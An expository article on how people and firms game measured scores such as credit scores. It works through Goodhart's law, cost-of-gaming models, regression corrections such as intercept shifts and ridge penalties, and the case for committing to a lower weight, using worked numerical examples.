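# Costly gaming of a measured score, compared with cheap talk

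## What a score measures and how agents distort it

A score combines measurable features of a person, firm or product into one number that predicts something harder to observe. The Fair Isaac Corporation's FICO credit score, for example, uses features such as the length of a borrower's credit history and the credit utilisation rate, the share of available credit in use, to predict whether the borrower will repay. A borrower who owes $900 on a single card with a $1,000 limit has a utilisation rate of 90 per cent. If the borrower spreads the same debt over three such cards, the rate falls to 30 per cent, which improves the score without changing the risk of default.

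The trick with the cards comes from Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019). *Scoring Strategic Agents* also quotes a 2017 warning by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, that borrowers were working so hard on their scores that the models might no longer be as informative as they once were. Similarly, hospitals admit healthier patients to improve their scorecards, and law schools hire their own graduates to climb the rankings. In each case the evaluator wants an accurate judgement, while those being scored want a favourable one. Economists model this conflict to find out when the distortion destroys information, when it only wastes effort, and which rule a well-informed evaluator should choose, given that people will react to it.

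### Goodhart's law, with and without gaming

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England in the 1970s. He wrote in a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The paper later appeared in a collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

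In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart calls his law a jocular footnote prompted by a particular failure. Around 1970 he had estimated how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, but it broke down within a couple of years. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart attributes much of the British breakdown to banks competing for deposits so fiercely that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back.

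Those borrowers wanted an interest margin and had no evident stake in what the money statistics showed. The original case therefore differs from that of the borrower with three cards, who changes a number because a lender will look at it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, describes the broader idea that the regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

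*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In the regressional type, selecting the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects for lucky errors, so the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest. In the extremal type, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it, as when gauges under-read winds stronger than they were designed to measure. In the causal type, the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, building enough windmills in one place changes the wind that their builders had measured. These three types can occur without anyone gaming the measure. In the adversarial type, another party with its own goals causes the divergence. The standard example is a perhaps apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people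 to breed cobras.

Scoring people who know about the score belongs to the adversarial type, so a remedy has to account for how they respond to it. A better gauge can fix wind measurements because the wind does not react to being measured, whereas borrowers respond to a new scoring formula.

### How far an agent will go

A small model describes how agents respond to a score. The *designer* turns measured features into a score or a decision and wants the result to match true quality. The *agent* is the person, firm or website being evaluated and wants a higher decision. Each feature has a *natural level* η, the value it would have if the agent left it alone. The agent can add a *distortion* d, which moves the measured feature to η + d but leaves true quality unchanged. The *weight* β is how much the decision rises when the measured feature rises by one unit.

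The cost of distorting a score varies between agents. An agent with *gaming ability* γ incurs a cost of d²/(2γ) for a distortion of d, so a higher γ makes the same distortion less costly. The word "ability" is a little narrow, since in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) γ also covers a website owner's interest in search engine optimisation and the money available for it, as well as skill at it. Among online sellers, γ can stand for a willingness to buy fake reviews.

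The agent weighs a gain of βd against the cost:

net gain = βd − d²/(2γ)

The natural level also raises the decision, by βη, but it does so whatever the agent chooses and therefore drops out of the comparison. Now consider a small further step of distortion. Its benefit per unit is β, however much distortion has gone before. Its cost per unit is d/γ, the slope of the cost curve, which starts at zero and climbs in proportion to d. The agent keeps going while β exceeds d/γ and stops where the two are equal:

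d = βγ

If the weight is 0.5 and gaming ability is 2, the formula gives a distortion of 1. Comparing that with a few other levels of distortion shows why the agent chooses it.

| Distortion | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first tenth of a unit of distortion costs a twentieth of the benefit it brings. When costs have this shape, a very small distortion costs almost nothing, so any agent with some gaming ability will distort at least a little as soon as the feature counts at all. Distortion stays finite because each further step costs more than the last but adds the same benefit. Past a distortion of 2, the agent would be worse off than with no distortion.

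Doubling the weight to 1 doubles the distortion to 2 and quadruples the agent's cost, from 0.25 to 1. An agent who cares twice as much about the decision behaves exactly as if their gaming ability, γ, were twice as large. The formula does not include the natural level, so strong and weak candidates with the same gaming ability distort by the same amount.

The quadratic cost is a simplification. With a fixed fee for the first step, such as opening a new card, agents would not distort at all when the stakes are small. Distortion excludes effort that improves the agent. Learning only the quirks of a test is distortion, but learning the subject is not, because it raises both the student's natural level and the quality behind it. Real preparation mixes the two, and Frankel and Kartik note that a college might value the ability to study for a test in its own right. If the designer cares enough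 about that ability, some of their conclusions about how much weight to give the test reverse.

### Distortion the designer can subtract

Whether gaming harms the designer depends on how much agents differ in gaming ability. Suppose every borrower has a gaming ability of 2 and the weight is 0.5. Every measured feature is then exactly 1 above its natural level, and a designer who knows this can subtract 1 to recover the natural levels exactly.

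In this case, every agent still bears the cost of distorting the score, but only to avoid a worse decision. A borrower who didn't distort it would save the cost of 0.25, but the designer would still subtract 1, and the decision the borrower received would be 0.5 lower.

Subtracting the distortion no longer works when gaming ability varies and is hidden. Suppose one borrower has a natural level of 9 and a gaming ability of 2, and distorts by 1. Another has a natural level of 7 and a gaming ability of 6, and distorts by 3. Both show up as 10. If the designer subtracts the average distortion of 2, both come out as 8, which is too low for the first borrower and too high for the second. The designer can't tell from a high measured feature alone whether it reflects quality or skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik are explicit that search engine optimisation causes this kind of loss because some website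 owners do more of it than others, not simply because it exists.

An older result explains why costly behaviour still sometimes sorts people correctly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, credits Michael Spence with showing that informed people may take observable, costly actions to signal credibly what they know. Spence made the argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose that some workers produce 1 and others 2, that employers cannot tell them apart, and that a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1, while the less productive workers would have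 to spend 1.5 for the same raise and so do not. Employers therefore pay each worker what that worker produces, even if the education taught nothing useful.

This works because of the *single-crossing condition*, which requires the marginal cost of raising the signal to be lower for agents of higher quality. The scoring model satisfies it when all agents have the same gaming ability γ. The marginal cost of raising a measured feature beyond x is (x − η)/γ, which is lower for an agent with a higher natural level η. The two borrowers at 10 violate the condition because their gaming abilities differ. The marginal cost is (10 − 9)/2 for the first and (10 − 7)/6 for the second. Both equal 0.5, so the borrowers face the same incentive at that point even though their natural levels differ by 2.

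### Three degrees of commitment

Since distortion grows with the weight, a designer might try to discourage it by giving the feature less weight. According to Ball, this tends to fail because agents then distort less, which makes the feature more informative and gives the designer a reason to raise the weight again. Agents who foresee this have no reason to distort less. To avoid this problem, the designer needs *commitment*, the power to announce a rule and keep to it even when the resulting data would justify another.

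Ball distinguishes three arrangements. Under *signalling*, no one commits to a rule in advance. The lender sees all the distorted features and makes the decision that looks best given what they reveal. Spence's employers are in this position. Under *scoring*, an intermediary commits to a formula that combines the features, and the lender sees only the resulting score. The lender can still decide as it likes, but it cannot reweight the features. Under *screening*, the lender commits to the decision itself as a function of the features. Ball restricts all three to linear rules and finds that less information is lost to distortion as commitment grows, though moving from signalling to scoring doesn't help in some special cases, such as when there is only one feature.

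A dominant search engine can commit to responding less to the page elements that website owners manipulate. A bank with many competitors has a harder time committing because, Frankel and Kartik argue, it would put itself at a disadvantage by making less than full use of credit information. They therefore use the outcome without commitment to predict what a competitive market will do.

### Messages that cost nothing

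In much of the older theory of screening, agents have no costly features and simply report their private information. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, has traditionally treated private information as soft, meaning that agents can lie about it freely, whereas admissions offices and lenders often work from measured scores.

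Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify *cheap talk*. The sender corresponds to the agent in the scoring model, and the receiver to the designer. Distortion becomes free in that model as gaming ability grows without limit, and d = βγ then has no upper bound. A sender who always wants a higher decision will make whichever claim leads to the highest one, whether or not it is true, so the receiver learns nothing from the claim. Free messages can still be informative when the sender's preferences partly agree with the receiver's.

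### The unexplained share

The *unexplained share* is the designer's mean squared error divided by the variance of true quality. It does not depend on the units of the score, so it can be used to compare these settings. The share is 0 for a designer with perfect knowledge and 1 for a designer who ignores the agent and uses the population average for every case. A badly mistaken rule can push it above 1. For a designer who uses the regression line fitted to the data at hand, the unexplained share equals 1 − R², where R² is the proportion of variation the regression accounts for. Any departure from that line adds further error.

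The share can exceed zero for reasons other than gaming. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the natural level equals quality plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The best weight is then 0.5, and half the variance of quality is unexplained even though no agent has distorted anything. If every agent acquires a gaming ability of 2, each distorts by 1 and loses 0.25 by doing so. The designer subtracts the distortion, and the unexplained share stays at 0.5, so the agents' losses have to be counted separately.

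## Regression scores when the cost of gaming is known

A designer who wants to subtract distortion has to know how large it will be. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, assume the designer knows this and work out what follows for scores built by regression. The designer uses records of an earlier group of people, who had no reason to distort anything, to estimate a linear rule, which is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features. The designer then publishes the rule. Later agents want a high prediction and can distort each feature at a cost, and the designer sees only the distorted features.

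Suppose the rule puts weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on two features. The cost parameter, which is the reciprocal of gaming ability γ, is 2 for both, so γ is 0.5 and the formula d = βγ gives distortions of 0.25 and 0.10. A designer who applies the old rule unchanged, known as the *naive rule*, then overpredicts for every agent by 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.145. In general:

overprediction = γ(β₁² + β₂² + …)

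Distortion raises the prediction by the sum of the squared weights divided by the cost parameter. The weights are squared because a higher weight makes agents distort more and also makes each unit of distortion add more to the prediction. Each agent spends half of this amount on distortion, which is 0.0725 in the example.

### Ridge regression as a partial remedy

Statisticians often shrink regression weights to prevent overfitting, even when no one is gaming the score. When data are limited, ordinary regression fits some of the random variation in the sample, and smaller weights make the predictions less sensitive to it. *Ridge regression* shrinks the weights by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(β₁² + β₂² + …). The penalty is equivalent to a cap on the sum of squared weights, and Hennessy and Goodhart point out that the same sum determines the overprediction.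 Halving the cap to avoid overfitting therefore also halves the overprediction.

Smaller weights also worsen the fit. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in the same model, for a designer who doesn't adjust the intercept. The added error is then the loss of fit from using the wrong weights plus the square of the overprediction. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and the two features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The naive rule overpredicts by 0.145, which adds 0.145², or 0.021, to the mean squared error. The best ridge penalty shrinks both weights by about 10 per cent and reduces the added error to 0.017.

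That improvement is fairly small, but some penalty is better than none, because the first small cut in the weights barely worsens the fit and immediately starts to reduce the overprediction. Kaur and colleagues prove that some penalty helps for any number of features, under a condition on how the features are correlated. They also find that the best penalty rises as the cost of gaming falls.

### Lowering the intercept

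The designer can do much better by changing the intercept. Since every prediction is too high by the same 0.145, lowering the intercept by 0.145 and keeping the original weights removes the added error completely. Hennessy and Goodhart derive this correction from a procedure that they hope will also work for other kinds of cost:

1. Fix a candidate set of weights.
2. Add to each training record the distortion that an agent facing those weights would choose.
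3. Choose the weights and intercept that predict best on the training data, distorted in this way.

In the example, when the candidate weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the second step adds 0.25 to the first feature and 0.10 to the second in every training record. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change how it varies with the outcome, so the best weights stay the same and only the intercept falls.

A designer who did not know the cost could find the same correction one round late, by re-estimating the regression on the first distorted group once their outcomes were known. This would give the old weights and an intercept lower by 0.145, but the predictions already made for that group would still be wrong.

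### Why the statistician penalises too little

After the correction agents face the same weights as before, so each still pays 0.0725 for distortion that the designer simply subtracts.

A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to reduce the waste from gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart compare the ridge penalty this statistician would choose with the choice of a planner who also counts the agents' costs. Raising the penalty slightly above the statistician's choice has almost no effect on accuracy but lowers the agents' costs, so the planner always chooses a larger penalty.

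Suppose the statistician in the example has unlimited data and so needs no penalty against overfitting. A planner who counts a unit of squared error the same as a unit of agents' costs would cut both weights by a fifth, to 0.4 and 0.16. This would raise the mean squared error by 0.0116 and lower the cost per agent by 0.0261.

Averaging several models can also reduce the waste. If one model puts a weight of 0.5 on the first feature only and another puts 0.5 on the second only, gaming either one costs an agent 0.0625. Their average puts 0.25 on each feature, and gaming it costs 0.031. Spreading the weight helps because the cost depends on squared weights. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the saving grows with the distance between the models.

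### Other shapes of cost

The quadratic cost is one member of a family in which a distortion of d costs |d|^p/(pγ), with p greater than 1. The agent again distorts until the marginal cost equals the weight, which for a positive weight gives:

d = (βγ)^(1/(p−1))

The agent's total cost always equals the gain in the prediction divided by p. The results below use the same weights and a γ of 0.5.

| Exponent p | Distortion at weight 0.5 | Distortion at weight 0.2 | Overprediction | Cost per agent |
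|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.313 | 0.104 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.594 | 0.054 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.689 | 0.007 |

As p approaches 1, each further unit of distortion costs nearly the same as the last, and agents distort either very little or a great deal, depending on whether the weight is below or above a threshold of 1/γ, which is 2 in this example. When p is 1.01, a weight of 1.8 leads to a distortion of about 0.00003 and a weight of 2.2 to one of about 13,800. A designer can then prevent nearly all gaming by keeping every weight below the threshold.

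When p is very large, the cost of distortion is almost zero up to one unit and prohibitive beyond that. Agents then move every feature that has any weight by about one unit, and the overprediction approaches the sum of the absolute weights, 0.7 in the example. This sum is the penalty in *lasso* regression, a relative of ridge that sets some weights to exactly zero. With p this large, shrinking a weight reduces the overprediction but barely changes the distortion, so agents stop distorting a feature only if it is dropped. The waste is negligible in this limit, even though the naive rule's error is at its largest.

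Work on robust statistics links the two penalties to gaming in a similar way. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) shows that lasso is equivalent to guarding against the worst disturbance of the features when each feature has its own limit. A single limit on the disturbance of all features together leads to a ridge-type penalty instead. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) likewise finds that, for yes-or-no decisions, the appropriate penalty depends on how the cost combines changes in different features.

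Distortion is proportional to the weight only in the quadratic case, which is why the overprediction there matches the ridge penalty exactly. The quadratic form is only a convenience for the intercept correction, because at any p above 1, agents with the same gaming ability distort by the same amount whatever their natural level, so a single subtraction is enough.

### Costs that depend on percentage distortion

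Subtracting the same amount from every prediction no longer works if the cost of a distortion depends on its size relative to the natural level. Hennessy and Goodhart think this kind of cost is more realistic in cases such as financial statements. In the quadratic version, a distortion of d costs d²/(2γη), where the natural level η is positive, and the agent chooses d = βγη. If the weight β and γ are both 0.5, every agent inflates the feature by 25 per cent. The naive rule then overpredicts by 1.25 for an agent with a natural level of 10, and by 2.5 for one with a natural level of 20.

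The designer now has to change the weight and can leave the intercept alone. The corrected weight w must give the right prediction after agents have responded to w itself:

w(1 + γw) = β

For a β of 0.5, the solution is about 0.414. Agents facing this weight inflate the feature by 20.7 per cent, so a natural level of 10 becomes 12.07, and 0.414 × 12.07 gives 5, the same as 0.5 × 10. This correction also lowers the weight of 0.2 to 0.183. Agents spend less on gaming under the lower weights; for example, the first agent's cost on the feature with a β of 0.5 falls from 0.625 to about 0.43.

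The equation does not always have a solution. With quadratic costs, the problem arises for features that count against the agent, such as debt. Suppose the correct weight on debt is −0.6 and γ is 0.5. If the designer posts a weight of −1, agents hide half their debt, and the score falls by 0.5 per unit of true debt. At −1.5, they hide three quarters, and the score falls by only 0.375. No posted weight makes the score fall by the required 0.6 per unit of true debt.

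Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that standard penalties such as ridge and lasso are also inappropriate for percentage costs, because the overprediction then depends on each agent's natural levels as well as on the weights.

### When some features are easier to game

Ridge regression applies the same penalty to every weight, which suits features that are equally hard to distort. If some are much easier to distort, the designer would want to shrink their weights more. Kaur and colleagues show that a designer limited to ridge may then do better by dropping some features, though the best ones to drop are not always the easiest to game. An easily gamed feature can be worth keeping if it predicts well and no harder-to-game substitute is available.

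Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients whose records list more diagnoses or more serious ones. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses, at a projected extra cost to the government of $40 billion in 2025. In a simulation of 5,000 patients with 30 health conditions, a ridge regression using 25 well-chosen conditions had an error about 40 per cent lower than one using all 30. It also did better than a proposal to exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the inflation, even though six of those groups occurred in the data and it kept them all.

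These figures come from simulated patients who are assumed to respond as the model predicts. None of the rules compared adjusts the intercept, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that no rule could improve on the intercept correction when the costs are known. The case for ridge therefore holds only if the designer cannot make that correction or does not know the costs.

### When the designer misjudges the cost

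In the two-feature example, a small mistake about the cost does little harm. If gaming ability is really 0.6 and the designer assumes 0.5, the intercept correction leaves an overprediction of 0.029. Larger mistakes can make ridge the safer choice. Kaur and colleagues give an example with one feature, a true weight of 1 and a γ between 0.5 and 2.5. If the designer assumes the midpoint and lowers the intercept by 1.5, the mean squared error rises by at most 1. A ridge rule that halves the weight and leaves the intercept alone adds at most 41/64, or about 0.64.

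If the midpoint is correct, however, the intercept correction adds no error and the ridge rule adds 0.39. The designer can also combine the two. Halving the weight and lowering the intercept by 0.375, the midpoint correction for that weight, limits the added error to 0.31.

Yes-or-no decisions can be far more sensitive to such mistakes. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that when costs are known, moving the threshold fully offsets the gaming, much as the intercept correction does for predictions. But for any error about the relative costs of distorting different features, however small, there is a population in which a rule that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than a coin toss under the true ones. These populations are worst cases, constructed to exploit the error. A designer who can observe agents before settling on a rule can instead estimate the costs from their behaviour,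 as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) do in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

### When agents differ

The intercept correction also requires all agents to distort by the same amount, which equal costs do not guarantee. In Gamba and Hennesy (2024), *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, borrowers distort a feature to get a lower interest rate. Improving a score lowers the rate by less when the score is already good, so weaker borrowers have more to gain and distort more, even if everyone faces the same quadratic cost. The order of the borrowers stays the same, so a suitably curved rule could still recover their natural levels, but a straight-line rule makes some errors.

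Unequal costs do not always lead to unequal distortion. In another version of the model, borrowers can either raise the feature by a fixed step or leave it alone, and the cost of the step varies between borrowers. If the weight is high enough, they all take the step, and lowering the intercept restores full accuracy. A lender who can commit to a rule may therefore do best to set the weight above its value in the clean data. Everyone then distorts the feature, which makes the predictions more accurate but increases the waste.

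When gaming costs are quadratic and everyone has the same stakes, people who differ in gaming ability always distort their measured features by different amounts. If those differences in ability are hidden, lowering the intercept corrects only the average distortion, as with the two borrowers whose features both measured 10.

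## One measured feature and hidden differences in gaming ability

The two borrowers who both measured 10 have natural levels of 9 and 7, and they look alike only because the lender chose a weight of 0.5. Halving the weight to 0.25 halves their distortions to 0.5 and 1.5, so their features become 9.5 and 8.5 and the better borrower measures higher. But a lender who has promised to multiply the feature by only 0.25 can give that borrower a decision just 0.25 higher, although the natural levels differ by 2.

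A lower weight therefore makes the feature more informative but stops the designer from using all of the information. Frankel and Kartik find the best compromise for a single feature. Their main result is that the designer should commit to a weight below the one a regression on the resulting data would support.

### Lost information and misuse

In this model, the designer observes x = η + mβγ and sets the decision at βx plus an intercept. The new term m is the stakes, which all agents share, so an agent's distortion is now mβγ. The designer wants the decision to match the natural level η, so natural level and true quality are the same here. The designer knows how natural levels and gaming abilities vary across the population but not their values for any one agent.

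The idea goes back to *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996), in which a supervisor distorts a report on a worker. The supervisor privately likes or dislikes the worker and incurs a quadratic penalty when the report departs from what management observes. The bias in the report equals the liking times the report's effect on the worker's pay, divided by the size of the penalty. This is the formula mβγ with liking in place of gaming ability. Management can't subtract the bias because it doesn't know whom the supervisor likes.

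Frankel and Kartik split the designer's mean squared error into two parts. *Lost information* is the error that would remain if the designer made the best straight-line estimate of η from the distorted feature. *Misuse* is the further error from using any other line. At a weight of zero, nobody distorts, so the feature reveals η perfectly. The designer ignores the feature, however, so the whole error is misuse. As the weight rises from zero, the designer relies more on the feature but loses more information.

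The total is easiest to calculate when natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated. Once the intercept has removed the average distortion, the decision misses an agent's natural level for two reasons. It passes on only a fraction β of the agent's difference from the average natural level, which leaves an error of (1 − β) times that difference. It also passes on a fraction β of the agent's unusual distortion, which is itself proportional to β, so this error is mβ² times the agent's difference from the average gaming ability. Squaring both, averaging over agents and dividing by the variance of η gives:

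unexplained share = (1 − β)² + k²β⁴

Here k is the feature's *susceptibility* to gaming. It equals the standard deviation of gaming ability times the stakes m, divided by the standard deviation of natural levels. When k and the weight are both 1, distortions have the same standard deviation across agents as natural levels.

### Naive, fixed-point and committed weights

The naive weight is 1, because the feature equals η in undistorted data. The formula then gives an unexplained share of k². This result favors the naive designer because it assumes a corrected intercept. If k, the stakes and both standard deviations all equal 1 and the average gaming ability is 2, leaving the intercept at zero adds 4 to the share.

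A designer who notices the problem might run a new regression on the distorted data. If agents are responding to a weight of β, this regression gives a weight of:

1/(1 + k²β²)

When k is 1, the naive weight of 1 leads to a new estimate of 0.5. Agents then distort less, so the next regression gives 0.8, and later ones give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. The estimates settle at 0.68, where a regression on the data agents produce in response to the rule gives the same weight again. The weight β of this fixed-point rule solves k²β³ + β = 1. The rule involves no misuse, and its unexplained share is 1 − β.

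Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer may reach the fixed point by repeated adjustment. With uncorrelated traits, this works only if k is below 2 or the designer adjusts cautiously. When k is 10, a designer who fully adopts each new estimate moves the weight from 1 to 0.01, then to 0.99, and it keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

A designer who can commit to a weight chooses the one that minimises the unexplained share, knowing that agents will respond to it. Setting the derivative of the share to zero gives 2k²β³ + β = 1. This equation differs from the fixed-point equation only by the factor of 2, which makes the solution smaller.

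| Susceptibility k | Naive share | Fixed-point weight | Fixed-point share | Committed weight | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.152 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.16 | 0.771 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.036 | 0.946 |

Frankel and Kartik give the weights for a k of 1. They don't report the shares or the other weights, which come from solving their equations.

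When k is above 1, most of the naive designer's error is misuse. At a k of 10, the unexplained share is 100. Lost information accounts for only 0.99 of that, and the other 99 come from treating a feature that now mostly reflects gaming as if it still measured quality. Moving to the fixed point removes all the misuse and also recovers some information, because the lower weight reduces distortion. The further step to the committed weight helps much less, and for uncorrelated traits it lowers the unexplained share by at most about 0.04 for any k.

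### Earnings reports and higher stakes

The fixed point is a natural fit for a stock market, since investors can't commit to underreact to a company's earnings. Fischer and Verrecchia modelled this in 2000, and *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) works through the algebra. A manager sees the firm's earnings and can misreport them at a quadratic cost. Some managers gain a lot from a higher share price, some gain little, and a few may want a lower one. Investors don't know which kind of manager they face, and the share price is their best estimate of the firm's value given the report. If true earnings measure that value without noise, the report's weight in the share price, β, solves the same equation as before, k²β³ + β = 1, with the spread of managers' motives in place of the spread of gaming ability.

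In the model, prices respond more to earnings when investors know more about what managers want. Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, tested this using 2006 rules that required firms to disclose how they paid their executives. Firms came under the rules at different times, so the study could compare firms that were already disclosing with firms that were not. Share prices' response to earnings rose at the disclosing firms relative to the others, mostly among firms reporting a profit. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much information misreporting destroys. The amount may be modest, because Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues find evidence in a large sample that earnings management is less common than earlier accounting research suggested.

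Raising the stakes has the opposite effect to disclosure. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when agents have more to gain, their behaviour reveals less about their natural levels and more about their gaming ability. At the fixed point in the table for a k of 1, the feature explains 68 per cent of the variance in natural levels and 32 per cent of the variance in gaming ability. Doubling the stakes raises k to 2 and makes both figures 50 per cent. At a k of 10 they are 20 and 80 per cent, so the feature mainly measures gaming ability.

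Frankel and Kartik also conclude that letting more people see a score can make it less informative for those already using it. If landlords start to check credit scores, for example, borrowers have more reason to game them, and the scores may become less informative for lenders.

### Why the designer should go below the fixed point

Setting the weight slightly below its fixed-point value improves accuracy, even though the designer is already making the best use of the data at the fixed point. Misuse is zero there and grows with the square of the departure from the best line, so a small cut in the weight adds very little misuse, while the loss of information starts to fall immediately.

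When k is 1, lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces lost information by 0.0064 and increases misuse by 0.0004, both measured as shares of the variance of quality. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces lost information by 0.064 and increases misuse by 0.036. The larger cut has about ten times the benefit but more than ninety times the harm, so the designer stops fairly soon, at a weight of 0.59.

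The committed weight stays fairly close to the fixed-point weight even for a very susceptible feature. Their ratio is 0.86 when k is 1 and 0.81 when k is 10. As k increases further, both weights approach zero, but Frankel and Kartik show that their ratio never falls below the cube root of a half, about 0.79.

A lower weight also benefits agents, because their gaming costs rise with the square of the weight. Moving from the fixed point to the committed weight reduces these costs by about a quarter when k is 1. A ridge penalty in the known-cost model reduces effort but makes the score less accurate, whereas here the first cuts below the fixed point reduce effort and improve accuracy. A government that also counts citizens' costs of gaming an eligibility rule would reduce the weight further.

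The promise is hard to keep. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their data gives 0.74, which is higher than the fixed point. The designer could then switch to 0.74 and reduce the unexplained share from 0.289 to 0.258. But agents who foresee the switch will distort more from the start.

Prendergast and Topel argue that firms solve a similar problem with bureaucratic rules. In their model, a firm harmed by favouritism gives supervisors' appraisals less weight in pay and promotion than their information would justify, and gives too much weight to measures that supervisors can't corrupt, such as seniority. In the extreme case where workers don't mind risk, the best contract doesn't base pay on appraisals at all. The firm still uses appraisals to assign people to jobs, and they are more accurate because pay doesn't depend on them.

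They also describe the opposite case. Supervisors enjoy having power over their subordinates' pay, and a firm can benefit if supervisors accept lower wages in return for that power. When that benefit is large enough, the firm makes pay depend more on appraisals, even though the appraisals become less accurate.

### How far rising costs limit the damage

With a quadratic cost, every agent's distortion is finite under any of the three rules, but that alone does not keep the score useful. The naive designer's unexplained share is k², so the naive score is better than giving everyone the average decision when k is below 1 and worse when k is above 1. The unexplained share grows without limit as k increases.

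The fixed-point and committed rules are both better than ignoring the feature at every value of k. The committed rule must be better, because the designer always gains by raising the weight slightly above zero. A small weight adds information about quality, while the error from gaming depends on the fourth power of the weight and is therefore negligible when the weight is small.

But the advantage over ignoring the feature can become very small. For a highly susceptible feature, the fixed-point weight and the proportion of quality that the score explains are both roughly k to the power of −2/3, so each tenfold increase in k divides that proportion by about 4.6. Lowering the weight doesn't eliminate gaming either. When k is 10, distortions still vary twice as much as natural levels under the fixed-point rule and 1.6 times as much under the committed one. As k grows without limit, the unexplained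 share approaches 1 under both rules, the same share that free messages leave unexplained when the sender always wants a higher decision.

Rising costs therefore slow the loss of information as gaming becomes easier, but when k is above 1, the designer benefits from this only if they lower the weight.

### When better agents game more, or less

The analysis so far assumes that natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, because students from better-off families tend to have better schooling and better test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible for online reviews, because a seller who buys fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

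Gaming does less harm when quality and gaming ability are positively correlated, because better agents distort the feature more, which widens the gap between good and bad agents. A negative correlation narrows that gap. The solutions for k = 1 show that the correlation has a large effect on accuracy.

| Correlation | Fixed-point weight | Fixed-point share | Committed weight | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
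| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.529 | 0.56 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.151 | 0.61 | 0.145 |

Commitment is worth 0.006 when the correlation is 0.5 and about 0.1 when it is −0.5. It can matter far more when the correlation is more strongly negative. For example, a k of 0.26 would be a fairly mild problem if the traits were uncorrelated. But with a correlation of −0.99, the fixed-point rule has a weight of 3.55 and leaves 69 per cent of quality unexplained, while the committed rule has a weight of 1.59 and leaves 1.2 per cent unexplained.

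Weights above 1 make sense here because worse agents distort more, which compresses the differences between agents. At a weight of 1.59, an extra unit of quality raises the feature by about 0.59, and multiplying by 1.59 nearly restores the full unit. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight raises it too far. Each regression yields a higher weight because the feature has become more compressed, and the higher weight gives worse agents more reason to distort. At a weight of 3.55, an extra unit of quality raises the feature by only 0.09.

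Even in this example the committed weight is well below the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik prove that it is below the fixed point for any correlation short of a perfect one, and below every fixed point with a positive weight if there are several. The committed weight is also below the naive weight of 1 whenever the correlation is zero or positive, but if the correlation is negative and more than twice k in size, the designer should use a weight above 1.

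### When gaming ability is worth rewarding

The argument for a low weight assumes that the designer wants to know only η. But a college, for example, may also value the ability to prepare for a test. For such cases, Frankel and Kartik consider a designer whose target is (1 − κ)η + κγ, where κ is the importance of gaming ability γ.

Suppose the stakes are 2 and the target is half the natural level η plus half the gaming ability γ. At a weight of 0.5, an agent distorts the feature by 2 × 0.5 × γ = γ, so the feature equals η + γ. Multiplying this by the weight gives exactly the target, so the designer makes no error at this fixed point and gains nothing from commitment.

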